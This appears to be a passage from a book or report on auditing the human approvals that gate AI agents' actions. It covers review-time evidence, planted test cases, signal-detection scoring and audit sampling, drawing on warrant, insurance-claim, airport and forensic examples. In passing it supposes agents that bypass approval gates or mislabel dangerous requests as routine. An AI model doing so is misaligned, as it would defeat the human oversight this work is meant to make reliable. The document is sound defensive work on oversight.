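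An approval can also go disastrously wrong after a review of ordinary length. In March 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, shot and killed Breonna Taylor in her home during a raid. de Figueiredo and colleagues cite reports that the judge who approved the warrant signed five warrants in 12 minutes. That averages 2 minutes 24 seconds each, slightly faster than the Utah median. Investigators later found that officers had lied to obtain the warrant. A more careful judge might have noticed how weak the stated grounds were, but reading more slowly is not enough to detect a plausible lie.

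### The dispute over Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Both sides in Bock's case accepted the computer records, but the American health insurer Cigna disputes the best-known figure about its reviewers and what that figure would prove if it were accurate.

In March 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Its reporters relied on company documents and interviews with former officials. The doctors used a system called PxDx, which flags claims whose diagnosis isn't one that Cigna accepts for the treatment.

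*Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, published by Becker's, quotes a former Cigna doctor who told ProPublica: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." That is a fifth of a second per claim. If doctors submitted claims in batches like this, the 1.2 seconds is the total time divided by the number of claims, not the time anyone spent on a particular claim.

Six patients sued Cigna in California. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where each side set out its case, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate, without offering another, and argued that it wouldn't support the patients' claims anyway. Cigna said its doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and can do so efficiently because the policies already reflect the medical literature. It also said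 that PxDx speeds up payment for covered treatments and that its doctors can overturn a denial on appeal. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

The disagreement is partly about what the doctor is supposed to decide. A second or two may be enough to check whether a code appears on a list, but the software has already done that, so the doctor adds nothing. Nobody could judge whether a particular patient needs the treatment in 1.2 seconds.

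Under the patients' health plans, a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd sided with the patients, holding that Cigna's reading conflicted with the plans' plain language. The patients had also relied on a California law under which only a competent clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary. Drozd wrote that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly couldn't even oversee the algorithm.

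The patients' factual claims are allegations, which Drozd had to treat as true because he was deciding only whether the case could continue. Courthouse News Service's *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) makes the same point. Drozd dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money.

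Three of the six patients had to drop out of the claims about PxDx because of Cigna's records. One of the company's medical officers swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the provider, and that no such letters existed for these three. The patients replied that Cigna routinely hides its use of the system, but they had no evidence. A patient who suspects that no doctor read their insurance claim may therefore depend on the insurer's own files to find out how it was handled.

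As of late 2026, no court had weighed the evidence in the case, so the 1.2-second figure remains an allegation. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the two sides reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and that lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses. They asked that the patients have until 29 October to argue that they should represent everyone affected, with the last reply due in March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for November 2027. A second lawsuit about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

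### Why a high approval rate proves little

Gulko approved 98.5% of the complaints he saw that day, and Utah's judges eventually approved 98% of applications. Rates this high can come from rubber-stamping, but a reviewer who sees mostly good requests should also approve most of them.

Suppose a company's approvers receive 10,000 requests in a year, and 1% of those requests are bad. The table shows how three different reviewers would perform.

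| Reviewer | Approval rate | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses every bad request and no others | 99% | 0 |
| Refuses one request in 100 at random | 99% | About 99 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100 |

The best reviewer and the random one have the same approval rate, so an auditor can't tell them apart without looking at which requests they refused. For the same reason, a company shouldn't set a quota for refusals. A reviewer who is short of them at the end of the month can turn down a few harmless requests, knowing that the agent will ask again.

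Over a short run, it is often unfair for an auditor to suspect a reviewer who has never refused anything, because all the requests may have been good. If each request has a 1% chance of being bad, a perfect reviewer has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of having nothing to refuse in 100 requests. The chance falls to about 5% after 300 requests and below 1% after 500. But if only one request in 1,000 is bad, the chance is still 74% after 300. The absence of refusals therefore means little until the auditor has some idea of how many requests were bad. Planted cases are one way to find out, because the company knows how many faulty requests it put in.

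Earlier checks also raise the approval rate. Pressler's software and staff had removed many faulty claims before Gulko saw the rest, so a low rejection rate at the last step may partly show that the earlier checks worked. McNulty objected that nobody at any step had checked the credit card agreement or the transfer of the debt.

Approval rates also depend on what the analyst counts. In the Utah data, judges approved 27,637 of 30,710 first submissions, or 90%. Excluding the 1,171 applications that ended in withdrawal raises the rate to almost 94%. But an officer might withdraw an application because the judge asked an awkward question, in which case the review worked without a denial. The same can happen at an approval gate. If Chen notices a wrong account number, has the agent correct it and approves the new request, a log of only final outcomes will show one approval and no sign that Chen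 caught an error.

Coding agents put many more requests to their users than police put to judges. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests. The company treated this as a sign of approval fatigue and cited it in support of auto mode's AI reviewer. But many requests are to run a test, or to edit a file that the user has just asked the agent to change, and an attentive user would approve those too. The 93% therefore doesn't show that users are tired of clicking, though they may well be. These users also refused 7% of requests, a much higher share than Gulko did.

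The 93% covers only requests that reached a person. Anthropic had reported in February 2026 that newer users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be supervising by watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong, rather than by approving each action. That can be sensible for code, which a developer can usually change back, but it would be a poor substitute for approval before a wire transfer.

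### Reading a reviewer's log

A single average hides most of what an auditor needs to know. Suppose the log for Chen's afternoon shows six first payments to new suppliers, ending with the $240,000 wire:

| Payment | Request opened | Documents opened | Approved | Time open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $104,000 | 16:31:10 | Invoice, contract | 16:34:02 | 2:52 |
| $131,000 | 16:34:05 | Invoice | 16:34:31 | 0:26 |
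| $118,000 | 16:52:00 | None | 17:05:00 | 13:00 |
| $126,000 | 17:03:40 | None | 17:05:00 | 1:20 |
| $109,000 | 17:04:10 | None | 17:05:00 | 0:50 |
| $240,000 | 17:22:10 | Invoice, contract | 17:24:40 | 2:30 |

The average review took three and a half minutes. The longest, of the $118,000 payment, may be one of the worst. The request was open for 13 minutes, but Chen opened no documents in that time and then approved it in the same second as two others. Chen may have been away from the screen. An open window doesn't prove that anyone is reading, and the Utah researchers treated their times as maximums for the same reason.

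A very short review time is stronger evidence of inattention than a long one is of attention. The auditor can use generous assumptions to work out the least time a proper review could take. If company policy requires Chen to check the invoice and the contract's payment terms, about 500 words in total, even someone reading at 650 words a minute needs 46 seconds. Chen can't have read both in the 26 seconds spent on the $131,000 payment, unless they had seen them earlier. The $109,000 payment passes this test at 50 seconds, even though Chen opened nothing, so the auditor also needs the record of which documents Chen opened.

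A minimum review time based on word count doesn't suit every decision. Chen might need a few seconds to compare two account numbers, whereas a ten-line change to a program could take an engineer an hour to understand. A company can set a more realistic minimum by timing a few experienced people as they review the same requests properly. The Utah researchers couldn't say how long a judge should take because they had no such baseline.

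Records of opened documents don't reliably show what Chen read. If the approval screen displays the invoice automatically, the log may not record anyone opening it. Chen may have read the contract on paper, or on a laptop while the phone showed only the request. And a click that opens a 40-page contract doesn't show that Chen found the account number in it. The operator's software also writes these entries, so they need the same protection against later changes as the approvals.

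Three approvals at exactly 17:05:00 suggest a batch. If each one required its own fingerprint check, they couldn't all have happened in the same second, so the auditor should find out whether one signature covered all three wires. A careful reviewer might still study requests all morning and submit the decisions together before lunch, in which case the log should record the documents being opened earlier. Reviewers may also need less time when requests are nearly identical. The Utah researchers accepted that a judge who has read one affidavit about a group of suspects can fairly spend less time on the next if only the name is different. Approval software can highlight what has changed since the last request, so that the reviewer doesn't miss a new account number among familiar text.

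With a few hundred approvals, the auditor can check whether difficult requests took longer. Suppose Chen's median review time is 50 seconds when a supplier's bank details match the signed contract and 52 seconds when they don't. Chen probably isn't noticing the mismatch. Medians of 50 seconds and four minutes would be much more reassuring. The auditor should sort the requests by facts that were fixed before the review, such as the amount or a change of account. Comparing approvals with refusals is less useful, because typing a reason for a refusal takes time. The agent's own risk label is also a poor guide, since a faulty agent may label a dangerous request as routine. Medians or rankings work better than averages, because one request left open overnight can distort the average of hundreds.

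Experienced reviewers object that they are simply fast, and some are right. A controller who has checked thousands of invoices knows where to look. In some of Utah's districts, the slowest judges took nine or ten times as long as the fastest, although over time each should have received a similar mix of applications. Either the fast judges were missing things or the slow ones were wasting time, and the times alone don't show which. Finding out requires checking whether the fast reviewers' decisions were correct. Until that is done, unusual speed justifies a closer look at a reviewer's approvals but doesn't establish that the reviewer did anything wrong.

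### Timers, and watching the people who approve

A company that worries about quick approvals might lock the "Approve" button for the first 60 seconds, but reviewers who don't intend to read the request can do something else until it unlocks. The timer also removes useful evidence, because a four-second glance like Gulko's would appear in the log as a review of just over a minute. If a company uses a timer, the auditor should look for approvals that cluster in the second or two after it ends.

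A question that the approver can answer only from the evidence is harder to get around. The software could ask Chen to type the last four digits of the supplier's account as they appear in the signed contract. Chen then has to find the contract, and the answer stays in the record. An assistant or a chatbot could look up the digits for Chen, but somebody or something would at least have compared them with the request.

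Review times, like any measure, become less reliable evidence for an auditor once staff know that their pay depends on them. Staff rewarded for long reviews will leave windows open, and staff rewarded for quick ones will approve contracts without opening them. After the robo-signing scandal, one settlement restricted paying signers by volume for this reason.

A company could try to check whether approvers are looking at the screen by logging keystrokes, taking screenshots or tracking eye movements through a webcam. This would be a serious intrusion, since the same tools would also record private messages and who else was in the room. Under the GDPR, employers may collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and most companies would struggle to justify filming a controller all day to check six approvals. Even if eye tracking showed that Chen looked at the account number,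 it wouldn't show whether Chen knew what the number should have been.

Records of when someone opened a request, which documents they viewed and when they decided are much less intrusive. They cover only the time a person spends reviewing requests, and the approval software already produces most of them. Staff should know that the company keeps these records, for how long and who can see them. The records can also protect approvers. For example, an approver blamed for a fraudulent wire can show that the company had sent them 400 other requests that day.

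Some of the most useful checks don't require monitoring individuals. An auditor can divide a team's working hours by the number of requests it handled. If the average is 43 seconds per request and a proper review takes five minutes, the company needs more reviewers or fewer requests, however hard its staff concentrate. When an auditor does need individual timings, the report can leave out names. de Figueiredo and colleagues replaced each judge's name with a number and combined three small districts where readers might have recognised someone. A company's auditor could do the same, and ask for a name only when one reviewer's approvals need explaining.

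## Testing reviewers with planted cases

To find out whether a fast reviewer is also a good one, an auditor needs requests whose right answer is already known. A company can write a few requests with deliberate faults, mix them in with the real ones and count how many of the faulty ones its reviewers catch.

Planted cases measure attention more directly than review times do. No one can tell from *Time open: 0:26* whether Chen would have noticed a wrong account number. Times can also stay the same while accuracy falls. *No stone unturned* tested people on searches in which they revealed the display as they went. They were less accurate at spotting targets when targets were rare, but their response times showed no sign of changing.

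### Building a planted case

Suppose the company wants to know whether its approvers compare a new supplier's account number with the signed contract. A test team invents a supplier, writes a contract and an invoice for $126,000, and changes two digits of the account number on the invoice. Everything else should look ordinary, including the small mistakes that real invoices contain. The team sends the invoice to the accounting agent, so that the agent files the request in its usual way. (If the agent notices the mismatch, the case never reaches Chen, and the company has learned something about the agent instead.)

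The team decides beforehand what counts as a catch. Refusing a payment because the account number is wrong counts, and so does asking about the number. Refusing because the department is over budget doesn't count, even though it would also stop the payment.

A reviewer who misses the fault will approve a convincing request to send $126,000 to the wrong account, so something other than the reviewer has to stop the payment. The payment system can keep a list of test requests that it must never pay. As a second safeguard, the team can use an account number that no bank will accept. The team should test both safeguards by approving a test request itself before sending any to Chen. If the agent deletes files, the planted request should point to a disposable copy. Chen may also call the supplier, so the phone number on the invoice has to reach someone on the test team.

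Approvals of planted cases stay in the log, and the company labels them after the test. Without the labels, an auditor who compares the log with the bank's list of wires would find approvals with no matching wire and no explanation. The company might also leave out the planted cases its reviewers missed. To prevent this, it can give the auditor a salted hash of the full list of planted cases and expected answers before the test starts. When the company later hands over the list, the auditor can check it against the hash and ask for the result of every case.

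Reviewers should know that the programme exists, but not which requests are planted. Knowing about it probably makes them more careful, so the results show how they review when they expect to be tested, which is representative as long as the company keeps testing them.

### What 17 out of 20 shows

If Chen catches 17 of 20 planted faults, the measured catch rate is 85%. With so few cases, luck could easily have moved the score by two or three. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. One standard method, the Wilson interval, works as follows for a measured rate p, a number of cases n and z = 1.96:

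(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For Chen this comes to (0.946 ± 0.184) ÷ 1.192, or 64% to 95%.

The auditor can conclude that Chen was not rubber-stamping these requests, because someone who approves everything scores zero, and someone who catches only half the faults would score 17 or more about once in 780 tests. The score is not enough to show that Chen meets a company standard of 80%, because the interval includes rates well below that. A score of 85% would be enough if the test had about 250 cases. The score also doesn't show that Chen is better than a colleague who caught 15, because the colleague's interval, 53% to 89%, overlaps Chen's.

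Few approvers handle enough requests for a test of 250 cases. The company in the earlier example had 41 wires needing approval in a quarter. Planting cases at 5% of that volume would give two a quarter, so collecting 20 would take two and a half years. The auditor may therefore have to pool several reviewers' results. If five reviewers together catch 85 of 100 faults, the confidence interval narrows to 77% to 91%.

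The pooled figure describes the team and may not match any individual reviewer's score. Scores of 20, 20, 19, 18 and 8 also add up to 85, but the fifth reviewer misses more than half the faults. Reviewers should get different cases where possible. If all five see the same 20, one unusually easy case adds five catches, and the interval makes the result look more certain than it is.

### Why refusing everything must not score well

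A reviewer who refuses every request catches all 20 planted faults, so the score must also count the good requests the reviewer refused. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out the four possible outcomes. For an approval gate, refusing a faulty request is a hit and approving it is a miss, while refusing a good request is a false alarm and approving it is a correct rejection. The last term comes from target searches, where it means correctly deciding that no target is present. To measure false alarms, the test team can plant faultless requests or use real ones that later turned out to be fine.

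Psychologists combine the two rates using signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell good from bad from their readiness to say "bad". Sensitivity, or d′, measures ability and equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. The criterion, or c, measures readiness and equals −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. A person with a higher c needs stronger evidence before they refuse.

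| Reviewer | Faulty requests refused | Good requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 85% | 2% | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Suspicious | 85% | 20% | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses almost everything | 99% | 99% | 0 | −2.3 |

The first two reviewers catch the same share of faults, but out of 1,000 good requests, the careful one blocks 20 and the suspicious one blocks 200. Most readers of an audit report will find the percentages of faults caught and good requests blocked clearer than d′.

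### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports have tested security officers with planted cases for years. Real weapons are so rare that an officer's ordinary record shows very little about how well they detect them, so many airports use threat image projection, software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that at many airports, under EU rules, officers who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. At the European airport they studied, officers caught 88% of the projected threats.

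Some of those threats were easy to recognise as fakes. Fifty-one officers rated 600 of the images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A heel might pass through a knife, or a bomb might float at an odd angle above neatly packed clothes. These problems were much more common in images of loose items in a tray (65%) than in images of bags (8%). An officer can score well on such images by learning to spot the software's mistakes.

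### Mock cases at a crime laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence mainly for the city's police, has slipped mock cases into its analysts' work since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality division prepares them. The division buys blood with a known alcohol content, gets drugs and guns that the police were about to destroy, and sends everything through the police property room under false names. It aims for mock cases equal to about 5% of each section's normal output.

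The center takes care to keep the mock evidence from affecting real investigations. Staff volunteers provide the fingerprints, which are stored in the local database under aliases. The mock fingerprint cases involve only property crimes and other non-violent crimes, because the laboratory searches prints from such crimes only in the local database. Any police officer named on a request is told afterwards, so that they don't reveal the test if an analyst calls with a question.

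By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 test cases, all satisfactorily by the center's standards. In 40 of them, firearms examiners knew they were being tested. Analysts recognised 51 of the other 861, or 6%, as tests. The clues included handwriting that looked too neat to be a police officer's and fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would normally hold it. Staff in the quality division began writing with their non-dominant hand. The division now gives analysts a gift card for each test they identify and charges them a dollar for each wrong guess. It uses the analysts' explanations to make later cases more convincing.

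A perfect score depends on what the testers count as an error. In one mock drug case, two people overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint analysis, so the analysis never happened. The center added another check but didn't count the case as unsatisfactory. The testers can also make mistakes. One analyst found methamphetamine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine, because the quality division had contaminated the sample.

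The test team should count separately the cases a reviewer declines to decide. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 558 decisions on bullets, cartridge cases and fragments for which the center knew the right answer. Examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a true match, but they called 225 of the comparisons (40%) inconclusive, including 74% of those between items from different guns. The center had deliberately chosen hard cases, and it accepts "inconclusive" as a sound answer when the marks are poor. An approval gate has a similar option if Chen can send a request to a manager. That is sometimes the right decision, but a reviewer who refers every difficult request would never miss a fault, so the team should also check whether the manager caught it.

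### Rare faults are easier to miss

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original finding by Wolfe and colleagues that the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Bad payment requests may well make up less than 1% of all payment requests.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had no reliable effect on people's ability to tell targets from other items, but it made them require more evidence before reporting a target, raising their criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so 1.8 may be an overestimate. Professional searchers, such as radiologists, didn't differ reliably from novices, so experience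 may not protect Chen from this shift.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on an experiment with 60 people. A planted case can't settle which explanation applies to Chen, because an approver could approve the wire either without paying attention or after seeing the odd account number and giving the supplier the benefit of the doubt.

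Most of this research used letters, X-rays or medical images, not invoices. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern among people labelling data for AI systems. Pooling several people's judgements usually reduced errors, but in one test where targets made up 10% of the items, individuals missed more than half of the targets and adding more judgements didn't help. Two-person approval is safer than a majority vote in this respect, because one refusal stops the action, but it gives little protection if both people tend to miss the same faults.

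The rate of planting therefore affects the result. If a company tests its reviewers for one afternoon with faults in half the requests, they will probably score better than they would in an ordinary week. A low, steady rate gives a fairer score. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests a year, 100 of them bad, adding 500 planted faults raises the share of faulty requests from 1% to 5.7%. Reviewing the planted faults at five minutes each takes about 42 hours a year. The catch rate then applies to real faults too, since reviewers see them in the same queue, but it may fall if the company stops planting.

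Planting cases may also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search for a rare T or O among similar letters. In an experiment with 81 people, adding test trials raised the hit rate on the real trials from 68.7% to 74.4%. The improvement was mainly for the letter that appeared in four-fifths of the tests, whose hit rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The other letter's hit rate rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A company that plants only wrong account numbers may therefore train its reviewers to find those but do little to help them notice a split invoice.

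Caruso and colleagues found that giving feedback after every trial made the effect of rarity worse, probably because people were nearly always told that there had been nothing to find. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on the test trials, and they recommend it, particularly after a miss. For an approval gate, these findings suggest telling Chen promptly about a missed planted case but not sending a "correct" message after each routine approval.

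Other studies are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases improved sensitivity no more than having two people screen each case. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect of rarity on detection. Only one, a burst of frequent targets with feedback, increased detection, and it also increased false alarms. A company should use planted cases mainly to measure its reviewers and not count on them to improve performance.

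### How well people catch errors in AI output

Recent experiments with known errors suggest that 17 out of 20 would be an unusually good score. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors who reviewed the drafts caught about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and a similar share of the omissions.

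In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the wrong ratings and objected to 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points, 41% at three and 55% at four. They also rarely changed their own ratings after objecting to the AI's. A company should therefore score what a reviewer did with a request, because a request approved despite doubts still goes ahead.

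In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python programming tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had an error that the automatic checks caught, and sometimes had an error that they missed. People readily noticed the errors that the automatic checks caught. They often missed the others while feeling confident, even though many had run checks of their own. Those checks were often too general to expose the error, and some people saw evidence of it but misread it. A log of their activity would have looked like a record of diligent review.

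*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that browses the web. In the first, where the errors were the agent's own, people and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes and ten of twelve attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three added items, although the browser showed two. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident in the agent than before. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy. A company that buys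 a clearer approval screen should test whether its reviewers catch more faults, since their confidence could be misleading.

### Drills with a false display

An ordinary planted case tests whether Chen notices a fault in the request. Schrock's draft on authorization receipts recommends a further test, "consented render-mismatch drills", in which the screen shows a different action from the one being approved. The drills measure whether approvers read what they sign, but the draft offers them only as advice to companies and sets out no procedure.

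Chen can't detect a false screen by reading it more carefully, so a fair drill has to provide a second source. For example, the signing app could display $24,000 while a separate message from the payment system shows $240,000. Chen passes by noticing the conflict and refusing to sign. If Chen signs, the signature will be valid, so the payment system must have marked that attempt as a test before the drill began. The drill also needs tight control because it requires software that can make the signing app display false details, which is what the thieves used against Bybit.

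### Recognisable tests, easy tests and trust

Reviewers talk to each other about tests, and some will learn to recognise them. The company can ask reviewers to flag any request they think is a test, as Houston does, and leave those cases out of the score. If Chen had recognised five of the 17 faults as tests, the result would be 12 out of 15, or 80%, with an interval from 55% to 93%. Reviewers must still refuse a faulty request when they flag it as a test. A reviewer who mistakes a real fraud for a test may refuse it and tell nobody, so every suspected fault has to go to someone who knows which cases are planted.

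Planted faults may also be easier to catch than real ones, because a thief puts more effort into a false invoice than a test team with a monthly target does. The airport figures give some reason for concern. Officers at one airport caught 88% of projected threats, whereas *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 95% comes from undercover tests at American checkpoints in 2015 that also covered searches of passengers. Still, a company that had only the 88% figure wouldn't know that miss rates could be so high.

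Past frauds and near misses are a good source of realistic cases. The company should report catch rates separately for easy and hard faults, since it can raise an overall rate by planting more easy ones. For the same reason, an outside auditor should choose some of the cases, or at least inspect them before the test. Even then, the catch rate applies only to the kinds of fault the test included.

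The last objection is that the company is deceiving its own staff. Telling them about the programme in advance partly answers this, which is presumably why Schrock's draft specifies consented drills. Hundl and colleagues consider staff support essential, and note that analysts can cite their blind results when lawyers question their competence in court. An approver blamed for a fraud could cite a good record in the same way. Staff are unlikely to keep supporting the programme if managers punish people for single misses, which the statistics wouldn't justify anyway. Chen's three misses are a reason to look at what those cases had in common, and perhaps to change the screen or the training.

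## How auditors sample approvals and re-check them

Planted cases show how reviewers handle faults that a test team invented. An auditor also needs to know what happened with real requests, but investigating every one fully would take too long. If a company's agents carried out 12,000 actions that needed approval last year, and each approval took an hour to investigate, the work would keep six or seven people busy for a year. The auditor therefore investigates a sample in depth and uses statistics to estimate how many of the rest have the same problems.

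Auditors need to sample only for checks that take a person's time, above all checking whether the review was informed. Software can verify 12,000 signatures in minutes and compare the approved action hashes with the actions that ran, so these checks can cover every approval. The PCAOB's standard on audit evidence says one reason to test every item is that the procedure can be automated and applied to the whole list.

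### Drawing the sample

The auditor should draw the sample from the actions that ran, not from the approval log. Suppose 300 of 12,000 actions bypassed the approval gate and so have no entry in the log. A sample drawn from the log can't include any of them, however large it is. A random sample of 59 from the list of actions that ran has about a 78% chance of including at least one.

Financial auditors follow the same rule. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, requires an auditor looking for omitted items to select from a source that includes them. To find sales that a company never recorded, for example, the auditor can start from its shipping documents. For agents, the equivalent source is a list of actions reconciled with outside records such as the bank's. The auditor should also draw a smaller sample from the actions that supposedly needed no approval, because the agent may have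 mislabelled some of them.

The auditor, rather than the operator, should select the items at random. A company that picks its own 59 can choose ones it knows are in order, and even honest staff may prefer tidy files. Every action must have a chance of being selected, and the sample should ideally cover the whole audit period. Otherwise a company could review actions carefully in the month when the auditors visit and approve everything without proper review the rest of the year.

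If the company hands over the full list of actions and its hash before the auditor draws the random numbers, it can't remove an awkward action after learning which ones were selected. The auditor should then ask promptly for the evidence on each selected action, to leave little time to write missing notes.

A single random sample from all 12,000 actions would consist mostly of small refunds. The auditor can instead divide the list into groups by how much harm a bad approval could do, and examine every action in the most serious group:

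| Group | Actions in the year | Actions examined | Conclusion if none deviates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First payments over $100,000 | 164 | 164 | No deviations in this group |
| Permanent deletions of customer data | 2,836 | 299 | 95% confidence that under 1% deviate |
| Refunds and other actions that are easy to reverse | 9,000 | 59 | 95% confidence that under 5% deviate |
| Total | 12,000 | 522 | |

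At an hour each, this takes 522 hours instead of 12,000. The auditor should count a split payment as one payment when applying the threshold. Under the PCAOB's evidence standard, an auditor who tests all items over a certain amount cannot project the results to the rest of the list, so the auditor cannot use the 164 large payments to draw conclusions about the refunds.

### How many approvals to examine

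In an audit sample, a deviation is an action whose required approval is missing, invalid or not shown to be informed. If a share p of all actions deviates, one action chosen at random is in order with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all in order with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants a sample so large that this would rarely happen if p were too high. With "rarely" set at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

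For p = 5%, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.0513 = 58.4, which rounds up to 59. For p = 1%, it is −2.996 ÷ −0.01005 = 298.1, which rounds up to 299. An auditor who examines 59 actions and finds no deviations can be 95% confident that under 5% of all actions deviate, because such a sample would turn up less than one time in 20 if the true rate were 5% or more.

The formula doesn't include the number of actions on the list, so a sample of 59 is enough for 12,000 actions or 12 million. The auditor is estimating a rate, and each random draw provides as much information about that rate in either list. Only short lists need smaller samples, such as 45 for a list of 100 actions.

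A clean sample of 59 from 12,000 approvals is compatible with almost 600 bad ones, or just under 5%. The PCAOB suggests a limit of 5% or less for an auditor who intends to rely heavily on a control, and 10% or more for one who has other evidence. It designed these limits for checking company accounts, where many payments without a recorded approval are correct anyway. A 5% limit would be hard to defend for an agent that permanently deletes patients' records.

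A sample with one deviation supports a much weaker conclusion. To find the highest rate still compatible with one deviation in 59, the auditor adds the chance of finding none to the chance of finding exactly one, and sets the total at 5%:

(1 − p)⁵⁹ + 59p(1 − p)⁵⁸ = 0.05

The solution is p = 7.8%, so the auditor can claim only that under about 8% of actions deviate. In the PCAOB's example, with a limit of 5% and a sample of 60, no deviations may be acceptable and two or more may be unacceptable. The example doesn't cover a single deviation, but by this calculation even one is too many, because 7.8% is above the 5% limit.

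An auditor who expects the odd deviation can plan for one from the start, with a larger sample:

| Highest acceptable rate | Sample if no deviations are allowed | Sample if one is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A company with few deviations is less likely to fail the test with the larger sample. If only 1% of its approvals deviate, a sample of 59 will include at least one deviation about 45% of the time, and the company will fail a test it should have passed. With 93 items and one deviation allowed, the chance of failing drops to about 24%.

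The auditor has to choose the plan before looking at any results. An auditor who starts with the 59-item plan, finds one deviation and then examines another 34 items to reach the 93-item plan gives the company two chances to pass. A company with a true deviation rate of 5% would then pass about 7.5% of the time, instead of 5% under either plan alone.

The auditor should also report what went wrong in each case. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether a deviation came from carelessness, a misunderstanding or something deliberate. One forged approval in 93 is within the plan's limit but still calls for a wider investigation, whereas one late approval probably doesn't.

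### Failures too rare for a sample

Random sampling can show that an approval process generally works, but it is a poor way to find a few frauds. Suppose three of the 12,000 approvals were for fraudulent payments. A random sample of 59 would have a 1.5% chance of including any of them, and a sample of 299 a 7% chance. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the auditor would have to examine about 7,600 approvals.

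Bad approvals may also come from one person. If one approver approved 200 of the 12,000 requests without reading them, those approvals are only 1.7% of the total, and a random sample of 59 has a 37% chance of missing them all. Auditors can avoid this by sampling at least a few approvals from every approver.

To find rare problems, the auditor can pick out suspicious items, such as approvals that took only a few seconds or came from a newly replaced key. Checking these in addition to the random sample is sensible, but the auditor must count the two groups separately, because finding that half of the suspicious approvals are bad doesn't mean that half of all approvals are.

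An AI model could now reread all 12,000 requests at little cost and refer the doubtful ones to a person. It might well find frauds that a sample of 59 would almost certainly miss. The auditor would first need to measure how many faults the model catches by testing it on planted cases. Even a perfect model could establish only whether the requests deserved approval, not whether Chen had considered them.

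US auditing rules, as the CAQ summarises them, require an auditor to test a control directly. The auditor can't infer that the control is effective just because other tests found no errors in the accounts. Companies sometimes argue that their approvals must work because nothing has gone wrong, but an agent could make no serious mistakes even if its approvers never read what they approve.

### Why a sign-off isn't enough

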